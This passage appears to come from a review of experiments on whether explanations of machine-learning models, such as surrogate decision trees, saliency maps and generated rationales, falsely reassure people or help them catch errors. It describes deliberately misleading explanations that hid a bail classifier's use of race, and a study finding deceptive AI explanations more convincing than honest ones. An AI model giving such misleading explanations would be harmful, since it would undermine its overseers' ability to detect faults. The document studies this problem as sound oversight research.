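The model was the same in every row, so most people who read an explanation that omitted race and gender approved a classifier they would probably have rejected if they had seen its rules. The instructions had correctly warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but they still read the listed features as the model's reasons. Fidelity doesn't explain the difference, because people trusted the explanation with the highest fidelity least.

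Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how many people were in each group. Their percentages, and their statement that trust rose by a factor of 9.8, fit counts of 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, though these groups total 40 people rather than 41. Even in groups this small, a gap as large as that between 1 of 11 and 8 of 9 would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The gap between 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming the expected features adds to trust.

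The other six students could explore several explanations of the same classifier, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because anyone who asked about race would see that the model used it. The students already suspected race, whereas a nurse checking the hospital robot in the same way would have to think of asking about the lamp.

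Lakkaraju and Bastani built the explanations to mislead, so their experiment shows that such explanations can persuade people with relevant training, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary surrogate would do so. Their theorem on perfect fidelity doesn't estimate this either. The bail model is also a classifier, and law students have firm views about what it should ignore, while few readers would have such views about the 50 features in a drone's decision tree.

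### Trust, reliance and error detection

The question about deployment measures stated trust, which is what people say about a system. Reliance is what they do with its output, and over-reliance means following the output when it is wrong. Error detection means noticing that an output, or a whole policy, is wrong. Stated trust does not always match the other two. For example, an operator may say she distrusts the hospital robot but let it run because checking every corridor takes too long. An operator who trusts the robot may still notice that it is heading for a blocked corridor.

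A rise in stated trust is false reassurance only if the system doesn't deserve that trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated a program for Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Explanations in all three formats tested (rules, charts and text) raised total scores on a trust questionnaire. Rules, the format closest to a surrogate, raised five of the six subscales, compared with three for charts and one for text. These scores alone can't show whether people were wrongly reassured or had learned that the program was good.

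Trust and error detection can even move in opposite directions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues that explanations don't make trust match reliability, quotes an earlier experiment in which people "performed best in conditions that they preferred and trusted the least" when the model was wrong. This is a reason to be careful with preference studies such as the one in which 19 of 20 people chose an explanation that named the missing precondition.

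Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both stated trust and reliance. They recruited 327 people, and 286 gave valid answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with advice from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only the classifier's label, some also saw the four words that most influenced it highlighted, and the rest saw the label with four random words highlighted.

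To check the highlighting, Papenmeier and colleagues gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. Each classifier repeated its original label for at least 97% of tweets when those words were the influential ones, and for 72% to 77% when they were random.

They measured reliance as the rate at which people switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

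| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

With the most accurate classifier, people who saw the influential words highlighted reported less trust than people who saw no explanation, but they were six times as likely to make an error by following the classifier. A researcher who had only the questionnaire answers would have concluded that the explanation made people more cautious. The explanation was faithful, since the highlighted words did drive the classifier's output.

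The 36% figure is uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to follow it when it was wrong, and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their results for this measure ambiguous and say the measure needs validation.

Papenmeier and colleagues also conclude that explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This holds for a classifier that is wrong about 97% of tweets, in a task where people can judge the answer for themselves. It tells us little about a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes, because an operator might never see a failure. People can also see that random words are random, whereas an unfaithful surrogate gives explanations that look meaningful but don't reflect the model. Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test explanations of this kind.

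### Empty and faulty explanations

An explanation may affect people partly just by being there. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library's copying machine to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard a real one, and 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies."

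In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request to enter age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

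Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. The median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was also higher in those two groups. But with ten people per group, a split of none against four would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so Eiband and colleagues give only descriptive results.

One of the explanations wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose salad after reading the empty explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise, which the group without explanations presumably never saw, rather than to an empty "because".

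The effect doesn't always appear. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received what the researchers call bogus explanations of an AI's predictions, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached them. Participants tended to stick to their own intuitions, and those given bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those given none. This may be because people have opinions about pop songs, so an explanation gives them something to disagree with.

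*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested whether a faulty explanation makes people trust a model less. Participants estimated a person's age from a photograph with help from a model. The researchers kept the model's predictions the same and varied the quality of the saliency maps. The maps did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the highlighting was random. If people don't react to random highlighting, they are unlikely to notice a subtler mismatch between a surrogate and a policy.

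### Right advice with a wrong reason

Experiments that pair correct advice with an incorrect explanation closely resemble the case of a surrogate that predicts the right action for the wrong reason. Such experiments are rare. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier research and lists ten studies with correct advice and a correct explanation, but only three with correct advice and an incorrect one.

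In their own experiment, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Participants worked without help, with an AI's advice alone, or with advice and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Afterwards they classified buildings on their own. People who had received incorrect explanations for correct advice did worse at this later task, and their descriptions of how to tell the styles apart contained faulty reasoning. A nurse would similarly learn the wrong rule from a tree that leaves out the lamp.

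Incorrect explanations also lowered the joint performance of the human and the AI. Participants would have reached the right answer by following correct advice, so some probably rejected it because the explanation looked wrong. This is the opposite of false reassurance, and it also leads to worse decisions when the advice is good.

Cabitza et al. (2024) also paired correct advice with misleading explanations, in logic puzzles. The explanations still influenced participants, which the paper calls an "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI). According to Spitzer and colleagues, an experiment on identifying birds found that incorrect explanations deceived people who knew nothing about birds. Users of a surrogate are often in a similar position, since they read it because they can't tell from the network what it is doing.

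### Wrong advice with a matching explanation

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an output and its explanation are wrong in the same way. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with help from what participants believed was an algorithm. For three applicants, the algorithm's score matched a rating the researchers had established beforehand. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the score.

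The charts for the wrong scores were also wrong. One showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV said she was fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues intended these errors to help participants, who could compare the chart with the CV, see that the score was too low and work out why.

Participants distinguished somewhat between wrong and accurate scores, with ratings on average 27 points away from the wrong ones and 15 points away from the accurate ones. But participants who saw charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no noticeable difference to ratings of accurate scores or to stated trust, but they raised people's sense that they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

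The effect on reliance was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing a chart and the distance from the wrong scores. It came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had written in advance that explanations might convince people instead of helping them understand. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in the charts' effect between accurate and wrong scores, but the reported F statistic of 7.40 corresponds to about 0.007, which is weaker but still reasonable evidence.

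Other experiments also found that explanations can mislead people, and that the effect differs between groups of users. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people replaced their own answer with an AI's wrong one. Among people without experience of AI, text explanations misled most often, at 73.3%. Text misled experienced people in only 36.9% of cases, but bar charts misled them in 59.0%. An explanation may therefore mislead the operators who use it even if it didn't mislead the engineers who tested it.

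*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied a question-answering game in which people could switch to an AI's answer. The AI's stated confidence poorly predicted when they switched, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. Relying on the explanation's quality is sensible if good explanations tend to come with good answers. But the quality of a surrogate explanation depends largely on how the researchers fitted and presented it, so a clear decision tree may accompany a bad policy.

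People are better at spotting explanations that make no sense in themselves. The abstract of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reposted by beSpacific, reports that participants found deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason didn't bear on the claim. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking didn't necessarily protect participants from deceptive explanations. A decision tree's explanation is always logical in this sense, because its conditions do lead to the action the tree predicts, but checking its logic can't show whether those conditions also led the network to that action.

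### Explanations from agents and robots

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) is one of the few of these experiments to involve an agent that acts over many steps. The agents have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), so an explanation can quote the reasons they acted on. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent did one thing rather than a specific alternative, produced higher trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them.

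The full explanations in that study were true, but they made people's trust less accurate by lowering it, since the system was trustworthy. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or too complex. People can therefore lose trust in a good agent when it gives its real reasons, just as the law students came to trust a model because of an explanation that hid its reasons.

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. The robot combined a model of the order of the steps with a model that made predictions from its sense of touch. Participants saw different explanations of its behaviour, and live displays of its internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did. But the kinds of explanation that raised trust most did not necessarily correspond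 to the components that contributed most to the robot's success. A designer who chose explanations by how much they raised trust could end up showing the less important part of the system.

A generated rationale need not have any connection to the agent's reasons beyond referring to the same moment of play. Ehsan and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected explanations that people gave while playing the arcade game Frogger, and trained a network to produce similar sentences for an agent's moves. They then asked participants how convincing, humanlike and understandable the sentences were, and which style gave them more confidence in the agent. Participants generally preferred the detailed rationales. These answers measure plausibility. A rationale such as "I waited for the truck to pass" gives a reason that a human player would have had, but the agent may have waited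 for a different reason.

Numbers can be just as persuasive. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI saw explanations from different agents, including one that only displayed the Q-values of its possible actions. Both groups showed what the researchers call "unwarranted faith in numbers", for different reasons. The hospital robot's Q-values could have the same effect, although they don't show what is wrong with corridor A.

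*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2023) starts from a distilled decision tree. The method gives a language model the path of tests that leads to the agent's action, and the model turns this path into a readable explanation and answers follow-up questions. In the user study, people found the results as helpful as explanations by a human expert. Working from the path limits how much the language model invents, but the model can't correct the path itself. If the tree tests the obstruction when the network responds to the lamp, the language model will give a fluent explanation, consistent with the tree, that the robot avoids obstructions.

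The study by Singh and colleagues with brittle coffee-making agents comes closest to testing whether people are falsely reassured about an agent, but its participants knew from the start that the agent had failed. None of the experiments above was a direct test, which would give people a policy with a hidden fault, let some of them read a surrogate that agrees with the policy in nearly all sampled states, and ask everyone whether to deploy the policy and where it might fail.

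### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by getting it right, rather than deferring because of an unavoidable bias. They also argue that most explanations don't make checking any easier.

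Five studies tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. In them, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which in one version was wrong on 6 of 30 mazes. Finding the way through a hard maze takes a long time, but following a drawn route is quick, and a wrong route visibly fails. Explanations that showed the route reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes. Over-reliance was also lower when the explanation was easier to understand and when participants earned more for correct answers.

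*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues similarly, based on the wider literature, that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They rarely do so well enough for the human and AI together to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that this account can explain many disappointing results but says that its limitations prevent it from applying to human-AI collaboration in general. Hunsicker's experiment with job applicants seems hard for the account to explain. Comparing a bar for English skills with a line in a CV takes seconds, but participants who saw charts still followed the wrong scores more closely. They may not have thought the check worth the effort, since nothing suggests that they earned more for accurate ratings. Or a check may have to be obvious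 as well as quick. A wrong route in the maze runs into a wall, but participants rating applicants had to decide to look up a language skill.

Contradictions in an explanation can alert people to errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes related work in which people were more likely to question an AI when its text and visual explanation conflicted, and were misled further when both were wrong in the same way. A surrogate such as a decision tree gives readers few such signals because it has no internal contradictions.

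The subject of an explanation also affects what a reader can easily check. With a planning agent's explanation, as in the maze, a user can go through the plan step by step and walk to corridor A to see whether it is blocked. With a surrogate, the user can check the tree's conditions the same way and find that A really is blocked. This probably increases trust, but it only verifies a fact about the corridor. Checking whether the obstruction made the network turn away requires an intervention test, which is hard for an operator to run but easy for a developer with a simulator.

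An alternative to explaining how a system works is to tell people where it fails. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave participants short descriptions of the cases in which an AI tended to be wrong. The descriptions improved overall accuracy, mainly by leading participants to rely on the AI more in all other cases, presumably because its errors now seemed confined to a known group. The expected benefit was that participants would correct the errors described, but they did so inconsistently.

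The extra reliance was useful in that experiment because the AI was good at the other cases, but it could be harmful with a learned policy. If researchers tell operators that the drones have trouble when many neighbours are within radio range, operators may relax whenever the sky looks empty, even though nobody has tested every such situation.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people do some of the checking before they can accept an output, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. This can help when people choose not to make the effort to check, but not when no available evidence would reveal the fault.

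### Evidence from practical use

Most of these participants were online volunteers or students with little at stake. An exception is the field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), run with MIT Solve, which selects promising solutions to social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 solutions that applicants had submitted to a global health competition.

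APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports on what appears to be the same experiment. Reviewers were more likely to defer to a wrong AI decision when it came with reasons, and they judged better without them. They passed over promising ideas that the AI had rejected and approved weak ones that it had recommended. The reviewers were doing real work, but the advice came from a language model assessing written proposals, and a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the judgment of human experts, who may be wrong too.

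Reassurance may also wear off. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, measured trust repeatedly while people used an intelligent system, instead of once at the end. With explanations, trust rose at first and then returned to its original level. If this is typical, 15-minute experiments overstate how long an explanation reassures people. But people may decide to deploy a policy soon after reading the explanation, before the reassurance fades. None of the studies described here followed operators who worked day to day with a learned policy and a surrogate explanation of it, so they don't show how often such explanations cause mistakes in practice.
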